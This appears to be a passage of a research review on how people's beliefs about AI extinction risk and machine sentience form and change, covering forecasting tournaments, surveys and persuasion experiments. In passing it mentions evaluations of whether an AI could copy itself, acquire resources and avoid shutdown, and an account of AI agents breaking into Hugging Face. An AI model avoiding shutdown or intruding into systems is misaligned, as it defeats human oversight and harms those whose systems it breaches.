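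Participants answered questions on all these subjects, explained their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Yet few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

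Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

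The first observation is weak support, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come with much more powerful AI should also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later. The second is stronger support, because people who had listened carefully to the other side should have had a better idea of its forecasts.

The discussion may also have been too limited to change minds. In comments on the Institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by then, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted video calls because they could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so superforecasters may often have had few experts left to argue with.

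Later results gave neither side a strong reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. People can therefore hold a stable view of extinction risk for years without any evidence that it is accurate.

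### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. The Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree try to work out together why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

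The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Some of the worried participants had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

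The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might settle their disagreement. Participants continued the discussion on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

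Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, once at the start and once at the end. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
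| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their average fell, because five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. Among the worried participants, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

The worried group moved some way towards the sceptics, but much of this shift probably had more to do with the news than with the sceptics' arguments. Three of those six attributed their change to how politicians and the public had reacted to recent advances in AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. One of the others cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

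Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap that remained. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their summaries of the opposing case closely resembled what the other side had written. Some still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. The summaries show that participants had heard the opposing arguments, but not that they had given them fair weight.

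The way participants were chosen limits how far the result generalises. The sceptics included only people whose estimates were 1% or lower after the tournament, so the Institute had selected people whom four months of discussion had left unconvinced. The worried participants were also chosen for the views they already held. The project shows that two such groups can argue for eight weeks without agreeing, but it does not measure how often well-informed people in general change their minds.

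### The disagreements that survived

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 developments by 2030 that might bring the two sides closer together, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them. The best of these for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points on average.

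Part of the reason is that, under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics could still change their minds a great deal if something surprising happened, but they had to consider such a change unlikely.

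The two sides also wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would concern them more. The worried participants cared most about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Progress on one side's question would often not change the other side's views.

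For both groups, another informative sign was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take such a change as a hint that important new evidence had appeared. If so, people may wait for colleagues who are themselves waiting, and a whole group's view could remain unchanged for longer than the evidence justifies.

The two sides agreed on some points. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being, was 30%, and the worried participants' was 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until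 2450.

Much of their disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The worried participants pointed out that many species had died out after more intelligent ones arrived, and feared the same would happen to humans once AI became much more capable.

Scientists in other fields seem to change their views more often when they work with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These scientists could run new studies together, whereas the two sides in the Institute's project mostly had arguments to exchange, because no study can yet show whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

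### Why newcomers moved and the well-informed did not

The participants in the Institute's projects were forecasters and specialists, so the stability of their beliefs doesn't show that the public is equally hard to persuade. They were also more used to thinking about tiny probabilities than the public. In one survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages.

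Different starting points explain part of the contrast with the Harvard audience. The average estimate at Harvard rose by 6.4 percentage points, 320 times the median sceptic's rise of 0.02. But the odds rose by similar factors, about 1.3 at Harvard and 1.2 for the sceptic. If Soares had raised the median sceptic's odds by a factor of 1.3 too, the sceptic's estimate would have gone from 0.10% to only 0.13%. To reach 25%, where the median worried participant started, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely in a world where AI causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't.

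This comparison is rough because it uses averages and medians, and individual sceptics' estimates moved in both directions. It also can't explain the differences within the Harvard audience, since newcomers and well-informed attendees started with similar estimates.

Those differences more likely arose because newcomers heard more that was new to them. Someone who has already adjusted their estimate for an argument has no reason to adjust it again when the argument is repeated. Opinion sampling also predicts these differences, since newcomers have fewer considerations to average.

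But Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the estimates of newcomers and those of attendees who had already heard a great deal about these arguments when they arrived. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the newcomers' estimates should have been lower. The effect of earlier talks and articles may have faded, or people who kept reading may have met counterarguments that cancelled it. Newcomers who spend an evening at such an event may also be unusually worried to begin with, which would hide a lasting effect among the others.

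The two groups differed in what they heard as well as in who they were. Kestin raised objections, but Soares was there to answer them, and no equally committed opponent spoke. In the Institute's projects, each side faced capable people who disagreed with it. Newcomers might have changed their views much less, or in both directions, if they had heard such a debate.

A deliberative poll on extinction risk could test this. Researchers would survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts from both sides, and then survey them again. The newcomers in the Harvard study were not a representative sample, and the balanced discussions in the Institute's projects did not include ordinary citizens.

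Such a poll should also include a randomly chosen group that answers the same questions without taking part, and a follow-up some months later to see whether any change lasted.

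## Evidence on beliefs about machine sentience

Anyone who talks to a chatbot gets some impression of whether it has feelings, whereas people asked about extinction have to judge something that has never happened. American surveys found no growth in belief in machine sentience between 2021 and late 2024, even as chatbots spread. But people's answers changed considerably within one sitting when a chatbot argued the case directly.

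### What changed after LaMDA and ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey is the best record of American opinion on machine sentience. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes its first wave, which reached 1,232 adults in November and December 2021. Two events then brought machine sentience into the news. The first was a Google engineer's claim in 2022 that its internal chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. The second was the release of ChatGPT that November.

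*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) found that 18.8% of Americans in 2023 said some existing AI was sentient, and 38.2% said AI could be. The share who said some existing AI was sentient had not changed significantly since 2021. By late 2024, the two figures were 17% and 35%, according to Pauketat and colleagues. With about 1,100 people per wave, chance alone can produce differences of three or four points, so neither fall is strong evidence that beliefs changed. For the same reason, the surveys could have missed a small rise after ChatGPT's release, but they would have detected a large one.

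Stable totals don't mean that individuals hold firm beliefs. If many people answered more or less at random, as in Converse's account, the totals would still be similar every year. In late 2024, 38% were not sure, which suggests that a large part of the public had no settled view. The Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but the comparison it published in February 2026 ends with 2024.

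People's answers did change when they rated AI's mental capacities on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that Americans attributed more mental capacity to existing AI than in 2021, particularly the ability to think analytically. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that ratings of AI's emotions and feelings rose too. A scale can register changes that a yes-or-no question misses, because someone whose rating of AI's feelings goes from 10 to 20 out of 100 will probably still say that AI is not sentient.

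The rise in perceived analytical ability is unsurprising after the release of ChatGPT, but it has little bearing on sentience. In another 2023 survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), 1,099 Americans rated language models on 14 capacities, and their answers fell into three clusters. One included thinking analytically, being rational and being friendly, another included seeking power and having one's own motives, and the third consisted of feelings and emotions. People can therefore become much more impressed by an AI's intelligence without becoming more likely to think it has feelings.

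The same survey found that people who attributed more mind to language models tended to see less existential risk from AI. We would expect the opposite if many people believed that only sentient AI can be dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attention to AI's dangers may make people care less about how AI is treated. But their overall mind score also included capacities such as upholding human values and keeping goals that are safe for humans. People who think language models have these qualities will naturally be less afraid of them, so the correlation doesn't show that people who believe AI has feelings fear it less.

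### Forecasts that depend on the question

Expectations about future AI look more changeable than beliefs about existing AI, but part of the change may come from the questionnaire. The median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI fell from 10 years away in 2021 to 5 years away in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues report a drop of three years, which doesn't match their own medians, and say it was not statistically significant.

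The instructions also changed between the two surveys. In 2021, respondents were supposed to enter 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 these codes were swapped. A respondent who carelessly typed 0 to mean "now" would have been counted as "never" in 2021, and so left out of the median, but as zero years in 2023. The swap could therefore have shortened the median forecast even if nobody's opinion had changed.

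In 2021, Americans' answers about sentient AI already depended on the form of the question. When Pauketat and colleagues asked whether sentient AI was possible, respondents were divided between yes, no and not sure. When asked how likely it was to exist within 100 years, most rated it as likely. When asked how many years it would take, most of those who didn't rule it out said 20 or fewer. Asking for a number of years makes it easy to assume that sentient AI will arrive at some point, while a "not sure" option reminds people that they may not know.

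### How many people see a mind in ChatGPT

The public seems much more credulous in a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024). Of the 300 Americans they surveyed, 67% thought it possible that ChatGPT was conscious, according to Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*. Kang and colleagues asked 123 South Koreans to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose the lowest rating, "completely unlikely".

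| What people said | Respondents | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | US adults, 2023 | 18.8% | *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* |
| Some existing AI is sentient | US adults, late 2024 | 17% | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Some existing AI is sentient, or not sure | US adults, late 2024 | 55% | Pauketat and colleagues |
| ChatGPT may be conscious | 300 Americans | 67% | Kang and colleagues |
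| It is not completely unlikely that Claude 3 Opus is conscious | 123 South Koreans | 91% | Kang and colleagues |

Most of the difference between 17% and 67% disappears once the "not sure" answers are included. Someone who puts the chance at 1% is counted in the 67%, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in the AIMS survey. The studies also measured different beliefs. These researchers use "consciousness" to mean having any subjective experience, which requires less than sentience does.

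People readily grant that a machine might be conscious. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a study by Scott and colleagues in which most users attributed at least some degree of consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. She adds that people still see much less sentience in AI than in living things. So although the 67% figure is good evidence that most people don't rule out AI consciousness, it is poor evidence that they believe in it.

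What people say may also differ from what they believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) makes this point about surveys like Colombatto and Fleming's, which treat answers as beliefs. Someone who calls ChatGPT conscious without meaning it literally would count as a believer in a yes-or-no survey. Someone who never uses the word but often says that the chatbot "cares", which normally implies that it has experiences, might not.

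### Whether using chatbots leads people to see minds in them

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that in Colombatto and Fleming's study, people attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT the more often they used it. Kang and colleagues found a similar link in South Korea. The correlation between using chatbots and thinking Claude might be conscious was 0.31 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Differences in use would therefore account for only about a tenth of the differences in how people ranked on this belief.

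A survey that measures chatbot use and belief only once can't show why the two are related. The natural interpretation is that spending hours with a fluent, attentive chatbot leads people to see a mind in it. But people who already feel that a chatbot understands them may talk to it more for that reason. Enthusiasm for technology may also lead people both to use chatbots and to think highly of them.

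A comparison in the AIMS survey points in the opposite direction. In late 2024, 64% of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. Yet the Prolific sample was less likely to think that sentient AI existed and more likely to deny it, by 64% to 45%. Groups with more experience of AI are therefore not always more likely to believe it is sentient. The comparison doesn't prove that experience makes people sceptical, because the Prolific sample was also more educated, more liberal and less religious.

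Both using AI and seeing stories about it may affect people's beliefs about it. In the 2021 AIMS survey, people who owned a robotic or AI device showed no more moral concern for AI than others and made similar forecasts about it. People who saw more films, news and other material about AI differed from those who saw less on five of the six measures of moral consideration and seven of the nine forecasts. But AI devices in 2021 were more likely to be robot vacuum cleaners or home assistants than something that could hold a long conversation. People who enjoy stories about robots may also have been more sympathetic to them already.

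To find out whether using a chatbot changes people's beliefs, researchers have to decide at random who uses one. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues did this in April 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the others had none.

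The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and made them enjoy it more. It also gave them a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They became less afraid of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. They did not become more hopeful about what AI could do for society. Schmidt and colleagues also measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot, but their abstract does not list a change in it among the main results.

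The experiment counts against the idea that a first conversation makes people generally more enthusiastic about AI, but it could easily have missed small effects. If the two groups were of equal size, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far answers typically lie from the average). The frequent users in the surveys had also talked to chatbots many times, which a single conversation with GPT-3.5 can't reproduce. A longer experiment could recruit people who rarely use chatbots and give a random half of them access for several months, while the other half waits until the experiment ends.

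### What in a chatbot's text suggests a mind

What a chatbot writes may affect people's beliefs about its sentience more than using it does. Kang and colleagues took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage for eight features, such as how much it reflected on the model's own inner states, expressed emotions or displayed knowledge. Then 123 South Korean participants, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one.

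Kang and colleagues analysed each participant separately, to see which features went with higher ratings from that person. For 82 of the 123, the eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance. These were the features that mattered most often:

| Feature | Participants for whom it was a significant predictor | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting on itself | 39 | More conscious |
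| Expressing its own emotions | 35 | More conscious |
| Displaying knowledge | 39 | Less conscious |

These numbers show how many participants each feature influenced, but not how much it changed their ratings. No feature influenced more than about a third of participants, and for another third, the eight features together did not reliably predict ratings.

People also differed in what made the AI seem conscious to them. Kang and colleagues sorted the participants into seven groups. Emotion mainly influenced one group, and unexpected ideas mainly influenced another. Fluent language made the AI seem less conscious to one group and more conscious to another. Designing a chatbot to sound less like a person might therefore make it seem less conscious to some users but more conscious to others.

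Kang and colleagues write that self-reflection and emotion "significantly increased perceived consciousness", but they didn't randomise these features. They used passages that Claude had written on different subjects, so a passage that showed a lot of knowledge may have differed in many other ways from one about loneliness. The features also overlapped. The researchers checked for this, but under their test they could have proceeded even if the other seven features predicted 90% of the variation in one. If passages in which Claude reflected on itself were usually emotional as well, it would be hard to tell which feature people were responding to.

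The participants were not typical of South Koreans, since 94% had a university degree and 70% were in their twenties or thirties. They gave their overall opinion of Claude only after reading the 99 passages, some of which showed the model reflecting on itself or expressing emotions. Nobody had asked for their opinion beforehand, so there is no way of knowing how much the passages changed it.

A stronger experiment would use two versions of the same answer that differ in one sentence about the chatbot's feelings. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* similarly proposes varying the outward signs of a mind separately from the system that produces them. If people then judge the same system very differently, their judgments depend on its words rather than on what they know about how it works.

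Hou and colleagues came close to this in the experiment on humanlike wording, which found little or no effect. But their participants read descriptions of language models written by someone else. It would make sense for people to ignore a description like "the model thinks about your question", which may be only a figure of speech, but respond to a chatbot's claim about itself, such as "I felt sad when you left".

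Many chatbots now deny having feelings. When Comșa asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, whether it was conscious, it replied that it had no feelings or inner life. She thinks the reply very likely reflects how companies train their models to answer such questions, not a real self-assessment. If users took such denials seriously, this training might help explain why belief in sentient AI hadn't risen by 2024. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to a chatbot that claimed feelings or to one that denied them.

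By Bayes' rule, neither answer should much change the beliefs of people who know about this training. If a model would deny having feelings whether or not it had any, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial should not change the reader's belief. The same applies to a model that claims to have feelings because the people whose writing it was trained on claim to have them. Most users probably don't reason this way, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that emotional language affects some of them even when they know a machine wrote it.

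### Telling people how chatbots work

The available evidence gives limited support to a common hope among critics of humanlike chatbots, that people will stop seeing minds in them once they understand the technology. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people continued to see a mind in a system after researchers told them it was artificial. It also cites a review of earlier studies, which found that people attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none.

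The second finding suggests that some of this language is only a convenient way of talking. People say that a satnav "thinks" they are on another road, and nobody needs to correct them. Telling users that a chatbot is artificial is also a weak test, because they already know that. Explaining how a language model produces its sentences would give most of them new information.

In Kang and colleagues' survey, however, people who knew more about language models were more likely to think that Claude might be conscious. The correlation was 0.34, slightly higher than the correlation with use. Some of these people may have followed the debate about machine consciousness and learned that it is unresolved. Others may have become interested in language models because the models already seemed conscious to them. The result weakens the assumption that knowledge leads to scepticism, though it doesn't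 show that an explanation would increase belief. The engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient also had technical knowledge, but he is only one person.

An explanation also can't settle the matter as error rates could in the drone experiment. Comșa points out that no scientific theory of consciousness is generally accepted, even for humans, and concludes that nobody can currently determine whether AI could be conscious. Two people could understand a language model equally well and still disagree about whether such a system could have experiences. Comșa therefore wants researchers to concentrate on why people see consciousness in AI and what happens when they do, which are questions that experiments can answer.

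### A chatbot that argued for digital humans

In one experiment, researchers tested whether a language model could change people's moral views about digital minds. They recruited 400 Americans on Prolific, chosen to match the population in age, gender and political orientation, and analyzed answers from 397. They asked about future "digital humans", described as complete computer simulations of people, including their bodies and brains, with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans.

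Participants rated how intelligent digital humans would be, how much they could suffer, and how bad it would be to harm them. Each scale ran from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human. Participants rated chimpanzees on the same scales.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk about either digital humans or chimpanzees. After explaining their view in writing, participants had four rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. The researchers had instructed the model to argue that harming the assigned being was as bad as harming a typical human, and had encouraged participants to object and ask questions. According to a later analysis, also by GPT-4o, most participants' messages were about whether the being could suffer.

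Afterwards, participants saw their original answers again and were told to change an answer only if their view had changed. The table shows each group's ratings of the being it had discussed, and the last column gives each rise as a share of the gap between the original rating and 100.

| Being discussed | Rating | Before | After | Rise | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans | How bad it is to harm them | 44.4 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 22% |
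| Digital humans | Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 10.0 | 22% |
| Digital humans | Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Chimpanzees | How bad it is to harm them | 83.9 | 87.6 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Chimpanzees | Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 21% |
| Chimpanzees | Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 7.3 | 17% |

Moral concern for digital humans rose by 12.5% of the scale, compared with at most 7% for the existential-risk ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments. The conversation format and the subject may each explain part of the difference, since few participants can have thought much about digital humans before. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participants read the same arguments as a fixed text.

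The researchers report the rise in concern as 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The rise was smaller relative to how much participants disagreed at the start, since 12.5 points is only about a third of the original ratings' standard deviation of 36.1. Participants also disagreed slightly more after the conversation than before it, which suggests that some changed their ratings a great deal and others hardly at all.

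The researchers call people's views on digital humans "highly malleable" and wonder whether these views are easier to change than views on animals. Concern for digital humans rose by more than three times as many points as concern for chimpanzees, but chimpanzees started at 83.9, so their rating had little room to rise. As a share of the distance left to the top of the scale, the two rises were almost the same, and so were the rises in perceived capacity to suffer. These results give no reason to think that people are more open-minded about digital beings than about animals.

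### How much of the change was sincere

The researchers acknowledge that demand effects probably account for some or much of the rise. Participants had just been through four rounds of argument for one conclusion when they were shown their old answers and invited to change them. Showing the old answers did, however, prevent people from giving a different number only because they had forgotten their first.

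To control for demand effects, the researchers used the participants who had discussed chimpanzees as a comparison group. Everyone rated digital humans twice, but only half had discussed them with GPT-4o. The rise in that half's ratings of digital humans was still highly significant. The comparison removes any general tendency to give higher ratings the second time, but not the pressure to agree with GPT-4o, because those who had heard it argue about chimpanzees had no reason to think they should change their answers about digital humans.

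People raised their ratings of moral concern more if they found the model more respectful, felt better understood by it or heard more new arguments from it. Each additional point for respect, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with a further increase of 4.2 points in moral concern, compared with 3.7 for feeling understood and 3.1 for new arguments. The association with new arguments is what one would expect if people revised their beliefs, but these correlations can't establish that they did. Someone who has been convinced, or wants to please, may afterwards describe the conversation more favourably.

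Asking the same people again later would be more informative, and the researchers planned to do this after about a month. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots changed beliefs for at least two months. But those beliefs concerned the real world, and people could be reminded of the evidence whenever the subject came up, whereas few people will come across digital humans in the news.

### Doubt about feelings and indifference to them

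People may care little about digital minds for two reasons. Sentience sceptics doubt that these minds could feel anything, so they see no victim. Others would care little even if digital minds could suffer, because the minds are not biological. The researchers call this indifference "substratism", by analogy with racism and speciesism. Evidence that digital minds can feel could change a sceptic's view but should make no difference to someone who is indifferent.

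The experiment did not rule out scepticism about sentience. Its description stated that digital humans would be as capable of suffering as biological ones, but participants didn't accept this, rating digital humans' capacity to suffer at an average of only 53.7 out of 100, against 87.3 for chimpanzees. The researchers conclude that low concern comes mainly from this scepticism, but warn that separating the two causes needs more research.

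The main evidence is that people who thought a being was more capable of suffering also thought it was worse to harm it. For beings rated equally intelligent, each additional point for the capacity to suffer went with 0.65 points more moral concern. Each additional point for intelligence went with only 0.12 points more. People therefore seem to care much more about whether a being can feel than about how intelligent it is.

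These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap in concern scepticism explains. At the start, concern for digital humans was 39.5 points lower than concern for chimpanzees. Digital humans were also rated 33.6 points lower on capacity to suffer, and multiplying that difference by 0.65 gives about 22 points of concern. Their higher rating for intelligence offsets about two of those points. Beliefs about suffering and intelligence therefore account for about 20 of the 39.5 points, or about half.

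The other half could be indifference, or people may think that a digital human could be restored from a copy, so harming it would do less permanent damage. A single answer on a scale is also a noisy measure of what someone believes, which tends to make the estimate for scepticism too low. But people who don't care about digital humans might justify their indifference by denying that digital humans can suffer, which would make the estimate too high.

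The conversations also test whether scepticism is the main obstacle. If it is, people whose concern for digital humans rose should also have come to see them as more capable of suffering. The researchers report that changes in views about suffering accounted for 5.92 points of the rise in concern for chimpanzees and 0.60 points of the rise for digital humans. These two figures appear to have been switched, because concern for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total. If so, those changes account for nearly half of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans. If the figures are correct as printed, those changes account for about a twentieth of it, and the researchers' conclusion loses much of its support.

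Looking only at people who rated digital humans as fully capable of suffering would measure indifference more directly. Any of them who still thought harming a digital human was much less bad than harming a biological one would need a reason other than scepticism. The researchers have published their anonymised data, so others can count these people.

The AIMS survey has the same difficulty. In 2021, 75% of Americans with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the group of beings whose interests matter morally. Support for including animals and the environment was significantly higher. The 52% who disagreed may be indifferent to sentient AIs, but many respondents may also have doubted that the AIs had feelings, even though the statements were explicitly about sentient AIs. Participants in the digital human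 experiment likewise didn't fully believe in feelings that the researchers had told them to assume.

Indifference to digital humans, which are copies of people, would also be weak evidence of how people regard a chatbot. In 2021, Americans showed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other kinds of AI. GPT-4o's arguments could rely on the copies' resemblance to humans. Someone persuaded that a perfect copy of a human brain can suffer has no obvious reason to think the same of ChatGPT, and the researchers didn't ask about existing AI before or after the conversations.

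## Whether it matters who delivers the message

When researchers have changed only who delivers a message about AI, people's beliefs have usually shifted by about the same amount whoever delivered it. The messenger seems to matter more when people suspect the messenger of siding with the other political party. But no experiment appears to have compared the same warning about extinction from a scientist, a chief executive, a politician or a religious leader, so the evidence on extinction warnings comes from surveys of whom people trust and from experiments on other subjects.

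### How a chief executive's warning could persuade

A trust cue is information about who is delivering a message, or who agrees with it, that people use to decide whether to accept it. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, his job is a trust cue. People can take it as evidence of his expertise, his motives or the group he belongs to.

A warning from someone who works in AI should worry people whatever their politics, and more than the same warning from someone outside the field, if they take that work as evidence of expertise.

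His motives could make the warning more convincing or less. His company makes money from AI, so he seems to be speaking against his own interests, which makes him easier to believe. But he might also want to impress investors with the power of his product, or to influence the rules his company will have to follow. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, which quotes its co-executive director, Amba Kak. She thinks company heads now support some regulation because they can't oppose all of it and want to be "in the driver's seat". A sceptical listener could explain their warnings in the same way.

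Bayes' rule shows how much the suspected motive matters. In this invented example, a listener puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks that a chief executive would be 60% likely to give the warning if the danger were real:

| Chance that he would warn even if there were no danger | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (warning hurts his business) | 12 | 57% |
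| 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% (warning helps his business) | 1.2 | 12% |

Two people can therefore agree that he is an expert and still respond very differently to him.

If people treat a speaker's job as a sign of group loyalty, their response to a warning should depend on which side they think the speaker is on. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the head of the Harris Poll in May as saying that AI companies other than Anthropic had "shifted to the right". A warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei should then persuade liberals more than conservatives, and one from Elon Musk, an ally of President Trump, should persuade conservatives more.

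Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a rough check of these predictions. The firm played scripts to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The late July script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Expertise alone would not explain this difference unless conservatives doubt that these men are experts. Group loyalty could explain it, but then Musk's name should have helped with conservatives. Because the script cited all three men together, the result can't show how people responded to each.

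In August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. This made the danger seem much more plausible to them. An actual event may persuade people who don't trust the companies' leaders, because they don't have to rely on anyone's judgment about the future. But the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, for example to admit that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and its summary gives no figures, so the names may have mattered less than it seems.

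### Whom Americans trust on AI

Americans think AI scientists are competent but are less sure they can trust them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,555 US adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 points, grouped under credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. A November 2023 survey asked about climate scientists. The table gives average ratings on seven of the points, from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

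| What people rated | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility: trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility: share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence: avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Lack of bias in their own area | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
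| Self-correction: mistakes get caught | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Benefit to me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

In 2025, people rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. An AI scientist who warns of extinction may therefore face more doubt about their motives than about their expertise. Ratings for self-correction hardly differed, so people don't seem to think AI scientists are unusually bad at catching mistakes in their field.

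Walter and colleagues conclude that worry about unintended consequences drives the negative view of AI scientists. AI scientists did get their lowest rating for avoiding unintended consequences, but in the 2025 comparison with scientists in general, the gaps for trustworthiness and personal benefit are at least as large. People who expect AI research to go wrong may also find it quite believable when a researcher warns that it could.

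Ratings of AI scientists differed little by political ideology. In 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a difference of 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The gap may have changed since then, because liberals and conservatives have moved apart in their fears about AI.

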